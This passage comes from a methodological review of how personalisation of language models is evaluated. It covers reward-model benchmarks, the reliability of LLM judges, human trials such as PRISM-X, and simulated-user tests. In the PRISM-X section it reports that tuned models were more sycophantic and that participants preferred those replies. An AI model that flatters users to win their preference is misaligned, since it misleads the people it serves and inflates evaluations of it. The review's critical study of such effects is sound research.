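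A rejected title for the same abstract would remove the shortcut, but real papers have only one title. Rezk and colleagues first had a language model write the rejected titles, but found that a simple classifier could recognise them. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes some of its rejected texts from other authors, whose subjects may differ, and has a language model write others in imitation of the user's style. With either kind of pair, the tester can at least report how much a method outperforms a pooled model trained on the same pairs.

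Retrieved examples in the prompt do worse than guidance by the pooled model at 0.5B and 1.5B parameters. They beat the best guided system by 1.7 points at 3B and 2.9 points at 7B, and Rezk and colleagues recommend them for models of at least 3B. The advice is sensible for a developer who wants better titles, but the gain may not come from personalization. Eight examples also show the model what a research title looks like, and similar papers by the same author supply words likely to appear in the new title. The study has no swapped-user control, such as examples from another author in the same field. Guided decoding may also have done worse because a 0.5B reward model was steering a 7B language model.

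In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) argue that using similarity to a user's own text to measure preference assumes a language model can't write anything better. An author who struggled to find a title might prefer the system's suggestion, but ROUGE would give it a low score for differing from the author's.

### A reward model scoring its own output

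When no text by the user is available, a tester might score the new responses with the reward model that guided them. Rezk and colleagues tried this on Pref-LaMP, counting how often each reward model scored a title it had guided above an unguided one. The pooled reward model did so 99.9% of the time at every model size. The rates for personalised methods ranged from about 48% for VPL to 97% for LoRe with alternating training. Yet titles guided by the pooled model gained at most 1.6 points of ROUGE-1, and those guided by LoRe with alternating training lost more than 4 points on average.

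Such a test is circular, since the system has already selected its text for a high score from the same judge. Best-of-N sampling shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a reward model assigns random scores, and the system writes 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The tester then uses the same reward model to compare it with one new response from the same language model. The highest of the 17 scores is equally likely to belong to any of the responses, so the kept response wins with probability 16/17, or 94%, even though a user would see no improvement.

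Testing a reward model on held-out pairs avoids this problem, because those responses predate the reward model and nobody selected them for scoring well on it. For new text, the judge has to be independent of the system that guided the writing. A different reward model trained on the same user's ratings is only partly independent, because it may have learned the same mistakes.

### Pairs built from a user's rubric

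*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) avoids Pref-LaMP's topic shortcut by having a language model write both responses to the same question. Its 2,830 questions, each from a different user, come from LaMP-QA, which also supplies the user's earlier posts and a rubric of about five things the user wants the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the rubric and another written to avoid it. Five annotators then rated every response from 1 to 5, and a sixth person oversaw rewrites of the unsatisfactory ones.

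| Average rating in the three subject areas | Meets the rubric | Avoids the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the user's rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |

The responses differ almost entirely in how well they suit the user. Ma and colleagues conclude that this is the only difference, but the rejected responses are also 0.4 to 0.7 points less helpful, so a reward model that detects generally good answers has an advantage. The responses also differ in writing style. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" picked the right response up to 65% of the time.

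Gemini 3 Flash got the best score in any subject area, 75.94% on questions about lifestyle and personal development. It also came first in society and culture, and in arts and entertainment. Since it wrote all the responses, it may have had an advantage in telling them apart.

The main results leave out the user profile, so the reward models had no information about the person whose preference they had to predict. Their scores show how often a generally good answer is also the right one for the individual, much as a pooled baseline would. The 76% is therefore weaker evidence than Ma and colleagues suggest that current reward models struggle with personalisation. When Gemini received the true rubric, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. This oracle condition shows that the pairs are clear enough to judge and that personalisation could add more than 20 points.

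The results with profiles are more relevant to adaptation. Adding a user's earlier posts directly to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict the rubric from those posts. Giving the reward models this predicted rubric restored the lost accuracy and often raised it slightly above the level without a profile. A profile raised the accuracy of personalised reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B in 12 of 15 cases. VPL, for example, rose from 67.3% to 70.5% on lifestyle questions, still below Gemini's score without a profile. Each user has only one question, so Ma and colleagues had to rebuild these methods to read a written profile instead of past ratings. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the original versions learn from preference pairs.

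### Do the benchmark scores predict better writing?

Ma and colleagues also checked whether success on their pairs carries over to generated text. They used six ordinary reward models to improve a small language model, by choosing the best of 16 responses and by reinforcement learning. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, then scored the results against each user's rubric. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the six models' ranking on each benchmark and the ranking of the text they produced, where 1 means the same order:

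| Benchmark | Best of 16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised pairs from Arena | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Personalised pairs from PRISM | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The new benchmark does better than the earlier ones, but its correlations are still low. With only six models, unrelated rankings would produce correlations with a standard deviation of 0.45. Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by pointing out that about a thousand pairs per subject area measure each model's accuracy to within 3 points. That is precise enough for the accuracies, but adding more pairs wouldn't remove the uncertainty that comes from correlating only six models.

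One model, InternLM2-1.8B, has a large effect on the result. It comes last on the benchmark, with accuracies between 49% and 59%, but produces the second-best text under both procedures. Without it, the correlation for best of 16 would be 0.70. Ma and colleagues stress another measure, NDCG, on which their benchmark scores 0.92 out of 1. NDCG gives most weight to the top of the list, and InternLM2-7B comes first in all the rankings. The benchmark therefore picked the best of these six models, but using it to discard the weakest would have eliminated the second best.

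The rubric judge favoured the same response as the human annotators in 97.5% of the benchmark's own pairs. These pairs are easy, however, because one response meets the rubric and the other was written to avoid it. The judge also scored the rejected responses much higher than people did, with an average of 0.39 compared with 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement on such different responses doesn't show that the judge can order responses as close together as those chosen from 16, which had averages between 0.18 and 0.23.

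### A language model in the user's place

Most users have no written rubric, so a tester may instead give a language model the user's profile or history and ask which response the user would prefer. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. Seventeen used language models to judge the results, and only ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable.

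*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) compared LLM judges' choices with the users' own answers. Each judge read a description of a person and chose between two responses. GPT-4, the best overall of four models, matched the person's real choice 73% of the time on PRISM, 64% on opinion surveys and 59% on reactions to distressing news. It reached 95% on a set of Reddit posts, but there one of the responses openly stated the trait in the description.

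The description contributed little even to GPT-4's 73% accuracy on PRISM. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the least informative item from each profile, its accuracy was still 73%, so it was apparently predicting what people in general would like. On the opinion surveys, though, the full profile raised accuracy from 59% to 63%.

A judge's stated certainty can identify its more reliable verdicts. When GPT-4 rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, it was right 91% of the time on PRISM and 80% of the time on the surveys, but these verdicts covered only 12% and 16% of the items, respectively. A benchmark that kept only these items would leave out most of the cases in which a user's taste is hard to guess. Newer judges may well do better than GPT-4, but they still can't infer preferences if the user's profile has no information about them.

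Past judgements might be more informative than a description. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option. Language models then predicted an annotator's judgements from up to eight others by the same person. Averaged over all set-ups, their accuracy was 48% on harmlessness and 51% on helpfulness, compared with 45% and 50% for the same models without examples. The best general set-up, which also included the annotators' spoken explanations of their choices, reached 58% and 56%.

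In a swapped-user control, the simulated judges were 2.8 points more accurate on harmlessness and 4.4 points more accurate on helpfulness when given examples from the right annotator instead of another one, which shows that part of their accuracy is personal. But they were not significantly more accurate than a rule that always predicts the annotator's most frequent answer. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judges predicted the answer correctly 36% to 37% of the time, barely more than the 33% expected from guessing among three options. He and colleagues also found that the judges were least accurate for annotators who often disagreed with others. A benchmark that uses such judges would be least reliable for the users who stand to gain most from adaptation.

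If a judge's errors are even-handed, they only make differences look smaller, as randomly reversed choices do. Suppose users prefer method P's replies to method Q's in a share w of comparisons, and the judge agrees with the user in a share a of them, whichever reply the user prefers. The judge then picks P in a share

aw + (1 − a)(1 − w).

With w = 60% and a = 73%, this is 54.6%. P's lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 4.6, so detecting it takes almost five times as many comparisons.

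The errors are often one-sided, which can change which method ranks first. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B gave personalised responses an average rating of 4.02, while people gave them 3.18. The language-model judges also marked 40% to 60% of a user's known attributes as relevant to a prompt, compared with about 20% for the human annotators. A system that mentions the user's job and hobbies in every reply could score well with such judges and still annoy the user. Balepur and colleagues saw a similar gap with a tool that writes research reports. A judge given a simulated user's papers favoured personalised suggestions over generic ones more than 90% of the time, but the five people in an early trial liked both kinds about equally. The researchers later had four language models predict 21 real users' ratings, and none did better than always giving the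 most common answer.

Judges also make the opposite mistake and overlook a preference that a reply should have followed. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 scenarios in which a user's earlier statements still apply, carry over to a new task or no longer matter. Each scenario has one suitable response and one with a deliberate error. On a sample of 100 scenarios, people recognised 94.4% of the responses that neglected an applicable preference, while the best language model recognised 63.9%. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly, so the main difficulty seems to be deciding how that information should affect the answer. In a benchmark, a judge with this weakness would score generic replies too highly.

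### What other people can confirm

Researchers often check a judge against human annotators who are not the users themselves. Li, Zhong and Kamalloo did this with nine annotators and 419 pairs of responses, and their judge agreed with the annotators' majority in 90% of cases. The annotators had read the same profile as the judge, so their agreement shows that the judge could identify which response fitted the profile better, but the person behind the profile might have chosen differently.

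Dong, Hu and Collier measured that difference on 300 survey questions. Three outsiders read a description of a respondent and voted on what that person would say. The majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3%. A judge can therefore be about as accurate as human annotators and still misjudge the user more than a third of the time.

Outsiders may not even agree among themselves. In a small study in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people took the viewpoint of a described user and compared answers to coding questions. They agreed with each other 94% of the time on the original questions but only 40% on versions adapted to that user. The 40% figure comes from just 24 comparisons, and the task was demanding. The language-model judges agreed with each other every time on the adapted questions, which shows that their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

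Only Ana can say whether she likes the reply, but annotators are still useful for questions they can answer from the evidence in front of them. They can check facts, compare a response with an explicit rubric, or notice that it ignores a preference stated in the conversation, as the people in the study by Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues did.

### Replacing the judge

A method's score can also change because the tester switched judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the responses fixed and compared several language models as general-purpose judges on four datasets. No model was best on all four. GLM-5.1 led on a set of deliberately misleading pairs with 90.0%, MiniMax-M2.7 on a broad set of instructions with 85.7%, and mimo-v2-pro on votes from Arena with 74.2%.

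Even good judges were sensitive to irrelevant details. Swapping the order of two responses changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts and 32% of those from Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest judge. Taking several votes from one model hardly helped, because the model tended to repeat its errors. On the misleading pairs, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with the majority of five.

Two judges can rank systems similarly even when their scores differ. Li, Zhong and Kamalloo scored the same responses with a second judge from another model family. The two judges' rankings of the systems had a correlation of 0.945, although their scores differed by about one point on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores of 7.9 in one study and 7.1 in another may therefore differ only because the studies used different judges.

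The differences between the judges in *PersEvalBench* are harder to correct. Kimi K2.5 flagged 66.5% of the errors but also 24.6% of the suitable responses. Qwen3-32B flagged only 2.5% of the suitable responses but missed two thirds of the errors. Replacing Kimi with Qwen would mostly raise the scores of systems that make many mistakes, narrowing the gap between them and systems that make few.

To check whether a judge favours one method, a tester can collect some users' own choices and compute the judge's accuracy separately for pairs where the user preferred P and pairs where the user preferred Q. Suppose the judge is right in 85% of the first group and 60% of the second. If users are evenly split between the methods, the judge will pick P in 62.5% of comparisons, which looks like a clear win for P.

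## Trials with the people the model was adapted to

Users can compare the systems themselves, so the tester doesn't need a substitute judge. Each method adapts to a participant as in an offline test. The tester then freezes the adapted systems, and the participant uses them and judges the results.

A trial can test personalisation only if its participants are the people whose histories the methods used. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, showed 34 people pairs of messages offering unprompted suggestions, one from a personalised assistant and one from an assistant without personalisation. Participants preferred the personalised message 62% of the time, although it had been fitted to a simulated user, not to them. The study is in effect a swapped-user control. It suggests that the personalised assistant wrote messages that many people like, but it gives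 no evidence that fitting messages to an individual helps.

### Each person judges every system

In a within-subject trial, each participant judges all the systems. Neutral labels such as "Model A" hide which system is which, and a random order or screen position keeps any one system from always coming first. The main advantage is that differences between people cancel out. If one participant rates two systems 85 and 80, and a stricter one rates them 45 and 40, both show the same 5-point gap.

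Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran such a trial with 530 people, who rated conversations from 0 to 100. Their figures show how much the design saves. Differences in how generously people rated had a variance of 144, and the remaining variation had a variance of 476. Each person rated each system four times, so the standard error of the gap between two systems is about

√(2 × 476 / (530 × 4)) = 0.67 points.

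If each person had instead used only one of the two systems, in eight conversations, it would have been

√(4 × (144 + 476/8) / 530) = 1.24 points.

Reducing that to 0.67 would take about 1,800 people. Both formulas assume that the gap between the systems is the same for everyone. If some people gain more from personalisation than others, both standard errors are larger.

### When one system affects the next

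Carry-over occurs when using one system changes how a person judges the next. Suppose people who have tried nothing else give a chatbot with memory 70 points and one without memory 66. People who start with the memory chatbot then find the other one forgetful and give it only 60, while people who start with the chatbot without memory still give the memory chatbot 70. With half of the participants randomly assigned to each order, the averages are 70 and 63, so the measured gap is 7 points instead of 4. Randomizing the order doesn't remove this error because the two carry-over effects are unequal.

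Even when participants see the systems side by side, their rating of one system can depend on how the others perform. In PRISM-X, participants saw four systems at once, and some received an error message in place of a system's first reply. Each error raised the ratings of the other systems by an average of 1.7 points.

A randomised parallel-group trial avoids carry-over by assigning each participant to a single system. It needs more people, but it is the only sound choice when the outcome builds up with use, as trust and closeness do. Medical trials can sometimes avoid carry-over by waiting for one drug to leave the body before giving the next, but chatbot users can't be made to forget a week of conversations before they try another system.

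Xuan and colleagues divided the same 34 people into three groups for a sequence of ten interactions. One group had an assistant that never changed, another had one that adapted after each round of feedback, and the third alternated between the two. The adaptive group gave the highest average ratings, and the alternating group's mostly fell in between. Several people in the alternating group could tell which interactions reflected their feedback, so a person who switches from an adaptive system to a fixed one may well notice that it no longer adapts. Each group had about 11 people, which is far too few to compare ratings reliably, since detecting a medium-sized difference would take about 64 per group.

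### The PRISM-X trial

The participants in PRISM-X came from the original PRISM study. Of its 1,500 participants, 530 returned about two years later, in September 2025. They had been born in 52 countries. Each person compared four systems:

| System | Language model | Information about the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Generic model | Llama 3.1 8B | None |
| Pooled tuning | The same model, trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings | None at the time of use |
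| Personalised tuning | The same model, trained with P-DPO on the same ratings | Ten learned tokens |
| Personalised prompting | Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters | A description in the prompt |

The trial uses pooled tuning as a baseline. P-DPO had been trained on data from all the participants, so the trial doesn't show how well the method would work for new users.

Everyone completed four rounds. In one they could talk about anything, and the others were about their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. The original study had not included wellbeing. A round had three stages:

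1. The participant wrote one prompt, read a reply from each system and chose the best.
2. The participant continued all four conversations for at least two minutes in total.
3. The participant ranked and rated the conversations, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each system.

The first choice is the cleanest comparison, since all four systems have answered the same prompt and the conversations have not yet diverged.

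| System | Share of first choices | Rating relative to the generic model | Weekly bid relative to the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Personalised prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the generic one, and their advantage was about the same in the conversations about wellbeing. Most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the individual, since pooled tuning achieved two thirds of the personalised model's gain in first choices and three quarters of its gain in ratings. Without the pooled baseline, the benefit of personalisation in ratings would have appeared four times as large.

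Participants also chose the reply that felt most personalised to them, which in 79% of rounds was the one they liked best. They picked the pooled model, which had no information about them, more often than the generic model, and picked the prompted model, which did have such information, less often than the generic model. A user's impression that a reply is personal is therefore poor evidence that the system has adapted to that user.

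### How large is the personal part?

Ratings for personalised and pooled tuning differed by 1.46 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 2.8). After the full conversations, people ranked the personalised model above the pooled one 51% of the time (interval 49% to 53%).

Even the gap of 1.46 depends on how the analysis treats technical errors. About 6.7% of conversations contained one, usually because no processor was free, and the pooled model had the most. An error in the first reply lowered a rating by about 56 points, so a small difference in error rates can look like a difference in quality. Kirk and colleagues analysed the ratings in six ways:

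| Treatment of errors | Personalised minus pooled |
|---|---|
| No correction | 4.0 |
| One correction for any error | 2.9 |
| Separate corrections for first-reply and later errors (main analysis) | 1.5 |
| Remove conversations with an error | 0.9 |
| Remove rounds with an error | 0.7 |
| Remove people who saw any error | 0.4 |

They conclude that their main findings are robust to this choice. The tuned models' lead over the generic one is robust, but the personal part nearly disappears in the last three rows. With a standard error of about 0.7 points, none of those three gaps is distinguishable from zero.

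The first choices give steadier evidence. The odds of choosing the personalised model were 1.12 times those of choosing the pooled one, and removing rounds or people with errors hardly changed this ratio. The difference is borderline significant (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple comparisons), so a small benefit from personalisation is likely but not established.

The benefit may also come from something other than the user's own tokens, such as P-DPO's training objective, which differs from DPO's. The trial did not run the personalised model with its generic tokens or with another participant's tokens. Either comparison would have helped separate the effect of the training from the effect of the personal information.

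A small gap is to be expected because PRISM's histories are short and many of its preferences are widely shared. Kirk and colleagues add that a pooled model can learn which answers suit which kinds of prompt. If people returned with the same interests and writing style, the pooled model may already have been partly adapted to them. The result applies to personalisation with a short history, and a method that learns from years of use could achieve more.

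### Longer replies win

All four systems were instructed to answer in about 50 words, but their first replies averaged 306 characters for the generic model, 355 for the tuned models and 262 for the prompted ones. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of a first choice by 1.57.

By a rough calculation, length alone could account for most of the advantage of pooled tuning and nearly all of the disadvantage of prompting. The tuned models' responses were 49 characters longer, which corresponds to a factor of 1.57^0.49 = 1.25 in the odds. Their observed odds relative to the generic model were 1.46 with personalised tuning and 1.31 with pooled tuning. The prompted models' responses were 44 characters shorter, which corresponds to a factor of 0.82, and their observed odds were 0.80.

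Kirk and colleagues found a similar result when they controlled for reply length. The personalised model kept a significant lead over the generic one, the pooled model's lead shrank more, and prompting no longer did significantly worse in choices and rankings. They take the personalised model's remaining lead as a sign that individual adaptation helps beyond length, but that lead also includes whatever pooled tuning would have achieved, because it is measured against the generic model. Comparing the personalised and pooled models directly gives better evidence, since their first replies were about the same length.

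Correcting for length can also remove real improvements, since some people may want fuller answers and a longer reply has room for more useful detail. A better control would be a generic model instructed to write about 60 words. If it did as well as the tuned models, a developer could get most of the benefit by changing the word count in the prompt.

The tuned models were also more sycophantic, and participants favored sycophantic replies. A preference trial alone therefore can't show that the preferred system serves people better.

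### How consistent people are with themselves

Participants both ranked and rated the same conversations, so Kirk and colleagues could measure how well two judgements by one person agree. They turned the ratings in each round into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the participant gave directly. The average Kendall's τ was 0.57, meaning the two rankings put about 79% of pairs in the same order. Both rankings had the same favourite system in 68.8% of rounds.

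This is the closest figure so far to a measured self-consistency ceiling, and it is well below the 90% that Dong and colleagues assumed. If agreement is 79%, the best possible predictor of a person's choices would be right about 79% to 88% of the time, by the same reasoning as for the 90% figure.

This level of agreement may not hold in other tests. Participants gave both judgements within minutes, while the conversations were still fresh, and a second judgement weeks later would probably agree less with the first. But several of the four systems were very similar, and people are likely to be more consistent when the choice is easier. Ranking and rating are also slightly different tasks.

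Other ways of asking gave similar results, with ratings and bids identifying the same favourite in 72% of cases. The bids are weaker evidence than real purchases because no subscriptions were available. Behaviour matched stated preferences much less often. The system that a participant wrote to first after the opening replies, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four systems. People may write more to a system because it is interesting or because it hasn't yet answered their question, so time spent with a system is a doubtful substitute for asking the user.

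### Five days with one chatbot

PRISM-X measured reactions to short conversations, while *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated use in a parallel-group trial at Google DeepMind. Participants talked to a chatbot about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, and the analysis includes 992 people. In one group, the chatbot received summaries of the participant's earlier sessions. In another, it received a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant's life, personality and values. The control group's chatbot had no personal information.

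In every group, participants felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and rated it as more useful and more competent. In the control group, closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first session to the fifth. With memory, it rose by only 0.03 points more per session, with a standard error of 0.03. Average closeness was almost identical, at 4.16 for the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire.

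Closeness rose by about 0.7 points in five days in the memory group and by about 0.6 in the control group, so most of the rise would have happened anyway. Without the control group, a developer could easily have credited all of it to the chatbot's growing knowledge of its users. Repeated exposure is the likely cause of the rise the two groups shared, although the topic changed with each session and some topics may have felt more personal than others.

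Both personalised groups rated their chatbot as clearly more personalised than the control group did, by 0.8 and 0.9 points, so a failure to notice the personalisation doesn't explain the lack of a difference. But the trial was designed to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations. In PRISM-X, the advantage of personalised tuning was only about 0.26 over the generic model on a comparable scale, and 0.07 over pooled tuning. A parallel-group trial would need thousands of people per group to detect an effect of 0.07.

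### A difference before there was anything to remember

The groups did differ on one outcome. After the first session, participants in both personalised groups said they were less likely than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know the user too early may feel intrusive.

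That can't explain the result for the memory group, whose chatbot had no memories in the first session. But its instructions already differed from the control chatbot's, which Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote as a possible cause. The personalised chatbots had a long set of rules on using personal details, including that very few replies should be generic. Their prompt also included a rule to match the user's tone and avoid dramatic language, which the published control prompt lacks. Any of these differences could have made the advice less persuasive.

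The first session therefore happens to measure the effect of the instructions alone. Any further effect from memory should appear as a change in the gap over the following days. The gap narrowed by 0.02 points per session (standard error about 0.025), so there is no clear evidence that memory affected advice uptake in either direction. In the questionnaire group, it narrowed by 0.05 points per session, which is weak evidence of a change (p = 0.046, not corrected for the many outcomes tested).

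Giving the control group the same instructions with an empty profile would have prevented the problem. Adding a swapped-user control group, in which the chatbot gets another participant's profile, would show whether people respond to being understood or simply to a chatbot that mentions personal details.

### Why prompting did badly

Personalised prompting came last in PRISM-X, but when Rezk and colleagues tested models on writing paper titles, the larger models did best when given examples from the user's history. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

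Rezk and colleagues put earlier examples of the author's own choices into the prompt, whereas PRISM-X used descriptions. Half of the PRISM-X participants had a prompt with only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment. The others had these facts plus their own written preferences and a profile that GPT-4o wrote from their conversations. Age and employment are weak guides to how someone likes a question answered, but the two kinds of prompt received similar ratings, so the richer information apparently made little difference. The profiles may have been less distinctive because GPT-4o's instructions included a sample profile of a man who values clear, factual and neutral answers.

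The measured outcomes differed. Giving a model examples from similar papers can make the title it generates share more words with the author's real title, regardless of the author's taste. In PRISM-X, people judged whether they liked an answer, and the answer was not compared with any existing text.

The prompted systems wrote the shortest replies, so people chose them first less often. A few words more or less are unlikely to have had the same effect on titles, which have a natural length.

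The size of the language model also had a surprising effect. Kirk and colleagues had randomly assigned participants to different versions of the prompted system, which makes this part of the experiment a parallel-group comparison. These approximate ratings follow from their regression estimates for conversations without errors:

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| 8B, no personal information | 59 |
| 8B, with a profile | 58 |
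| 8B, demographic facts only | 57 |
| 70B, with a profile | 52 |
| 70B, demographic facts only | 51 |

Adding personal information to the prompt made little difference with the 8B model. Most of prompting's deficit comes from the 70B model, although one would normally expect it to write better answers. It may have done worse because it kept more strictly to the word limit. The trial didn't include a 70B model without personal information, so it can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

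These results therefore do not establish that prompting harms personalisation. Kirk and colleagues say that they did not optimise their prompts and that prompting probably works better with leading models. For a developer, the more useful finding is that descriptions of the user did not help here, even though the prompts used 175 to 581 tokens, compared with only ten per user for personalised tuning. A trial comparing retrieved examples, a written profile and no personal information would be much more conclusive if it used the same people and model throughout and kept reply lengths similar.

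### Cost, drop-out and old models

Paying participants costs less than one might expect. PRISM-X paid £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in total, not counting the original data collection. The Google DeepMind trial paid $20 an hour, or roughly $60,000 in total, including the questionnaire and bonuses. Both totals leave out recruitment fees, computing and the researchers' time. The greater obstacle is that every new method needs another trial, whereas an offline test can reuse the same ratings indefinitely.

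Drop-out affects the two designs differently. Only 35% of the original PRISM participants came back. They were somewhat older than those who didn't but similar in most other recorded characteristics, though they may have been more interested in AI. This limits how far the results apply to other people, but it doesn't favour any of the four systems, because participants decided whether to return before using them. In a parallel-group trial, people who dislike their system may leave, so only its more satisfied users remain. In the five-day trial, 9.8% of those who finished the first session dropped out, and the rates did not differ significantly between groups.

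The study's long timeline is a further problem. The PRISM ratings date from 2023 and concern models of that period, participants returned in 2025, and the results appeared in May 2026. By then Llama 3.1 8B was far behind the best models. The share of participants who used language models daily had also risen, from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025. When participants saw their old instructions for an ideal assistant, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences, although 47% made edits when invited to.

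The findings on prompting will probably become outdated sooner than those comparing pooled and personalised tuning. Prompting depends on how well a model can use a description of the user, and newer models may be much better at this. The tuning comparison depends more on how much people differ and how much history they supply, which a better base model doesn't directly change. Testers could check this with a panel of people who return regularly and whose histories grow between rounds.

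## Interactive tests with simulated users

Some adaptation methods ask the user questions and learn from the answers. A tester can't give such a method a fixed history, because choosing good questions is part of the skill being tested. A recorded history also lacks most of the answers. Jonas's 20 comparisons, for example, don't include an answer to "How much detail do you want in a recipe?" If the tester allowed only questions that the comparisons answer, the method might not be able to ask the best one.

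The tester no longer controls the history h in the score S(M; u, h, b, t, j), because h results from the method's questions and the user's answers. The tester can still hold the user's preferences, the number of questions and the final tasks constant.

If all methods choose from the same short list of questions, people can answer the whole list in advance. A method that may ask five of 15 questions can choose any of 3,003 sets, and one completed questionnaire covers them all. If methods ask free-form questions, someone has to reply during the test, and researchers often use simulated users to avoid running a new human trial for every version of a method.

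### A hidden profile that changes

An interactive test can follow these steps:

1. The tester writes a profile of preferences and shows it only to the simulated user.
2. The method starts with no information about the user and works through some learning tasks, during which it may ask questions or receive corrections.
3. The tester stops all feedback and scores the method on new tasks.
4. The tester changes the profile without telling the method, and the learning tasks resume.
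5. The tester stops the feedback again and scores the method on new tasks under the changed profile.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) uses this design, with steps 2 to 5 as its four phases. In the household tasks, 40 simulated users ask for things such as their favourite drink, and an agent picks one of four actions. In the shopping tasks, the agent shops for 20 simulated users, each time choosing one of three products or buying nothing. A product is right only if the user accepts every listed feature. The learning tasks after the change repeat those before it, so only the correct answers differ.

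GPT-4o ran the agents and played the users, while a simple program checked the purchases. One agent had no memory. The other three kept notes about each user, but one learned only by asking questions before acting (at most one per task), one learned only from corrections after mistakes, and one did both. This table shows their success rates on the test tasks:

| Agent | Household, first profile | Household, changed profile | Shopping, first profile | Shopping, changed profile |
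|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After the household profiles changed, the agent that only asked questions did worse than the agent without memory. In one example, it had noted that the user liked herbal tea, so it did not ask again and kept bringing tea after the user had switched to coffee. A test that ended before the change would not have revealed this weakness.

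In the household tasks, the agent with both kinds of feedback scored 70.5% before the change and recovered to 68.8% after it. But the agent without memory improved by more than 12 points, so the benefit of the notes over having no memory fell from 38 points to 24. That improvement suggests that the changed profiles were easier to guess. Liang and colleagues had deliberately given the original users unusual tastes and then reversed them, so that a user who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy, for instance, now wanted an energy drink.

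In the shopping tasks, all three agents with memory scored 22 to 29 points higher after the simulated users' preferences changed. The agents had practised on twice as many tasks by then, and the second set of test tasks may also have been easier for them. A control group of simulated users whose preferences never change would separate these effects from the effect of the change in preferences.

### Mistakes made while learning

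The final success rate leaves out the mistakes that a user had to put up with along the way. Liang and colleagues measure these with the average cumulative personalisation error,

ACPE_t = (PE_1 + PE_2 + … + PE_t) / t,

where PE_s is the share of tasks that the agent gets wrong in round s of a learning phase. Suppose one agent has error rates of 60%, 40%, 20% and 20% in four rounds, and another has 30%, 25%, 20% and 20%. They end equally good, but their average errors are 35% and about 24%. In the experiments, the agent with questions and corrections had the lowest average error, even where its final success rate was nearly the same as that of the agent with corrections only.

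The measure doesn't count the questions that prevented those mistakes. Liang and colleagues separately report the share of tasks with any feedback, but a task with one question counts the same as a task with a question and a correction. Answering a question takes the user a different amount of effort than undoing a wrong purchase, so a report should count questions and corrections separately.

Their theoretical analysis shows why an agent needs both kinds of feedback. Suppose a user's preferences change K times over T tasks, a share γ of the tasks is ambiguous, and the agent may ask k questions with m possible answers on each ambiguous task. The expected number of mistakes is then at most about

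K + γT / m^k.

With 1,000 tasks, three changes, and one four-way question for each of the 200 ambiguous tasks, the bound is 3 + 200/4 = 53 mistakes. A second question for each ambiguous task reduces it to between 15 and 16. The result assumes that users always answer truthfully, that each question rules out wrong options as efficiently as possible, and that one correction teaches the agent everything it needs until the next change. The agents in the experiments were far from this ideal, since even the best failed about 30% of the household test tasks.

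### Questions needed and adaptivity

Another way to measure learning speed is to count the questions a method needs to reach a given score, as in the earlier comparison of the questioning method CAPE with a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Bose and colleagues found that the language model needed about seven times as many questions as CAPE on medical problems, an even larger ratio than on mathematics.

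They also measure adaptivity, which is how often different answers lead to different next questions. The tester takes two users with the same conversation so far, asks both the same question and selects cases in which their answers differ. If a' and a″ are the next questions for the two users, then

adaptivity = P(a' ≠ a″ | same conversation so far, same question, different answers).

The table includes CollabLLM, a language model trained to be a good conversation partner in general.

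| Problems | Reinforcement learning | CollabLLM | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 21% | 28% | 49% |
| Mathematics | 0% | 44% | 39% |
| Social reasoning | 28% | 38% | 62% |
| Common sense | 22% | 37% | 43% |

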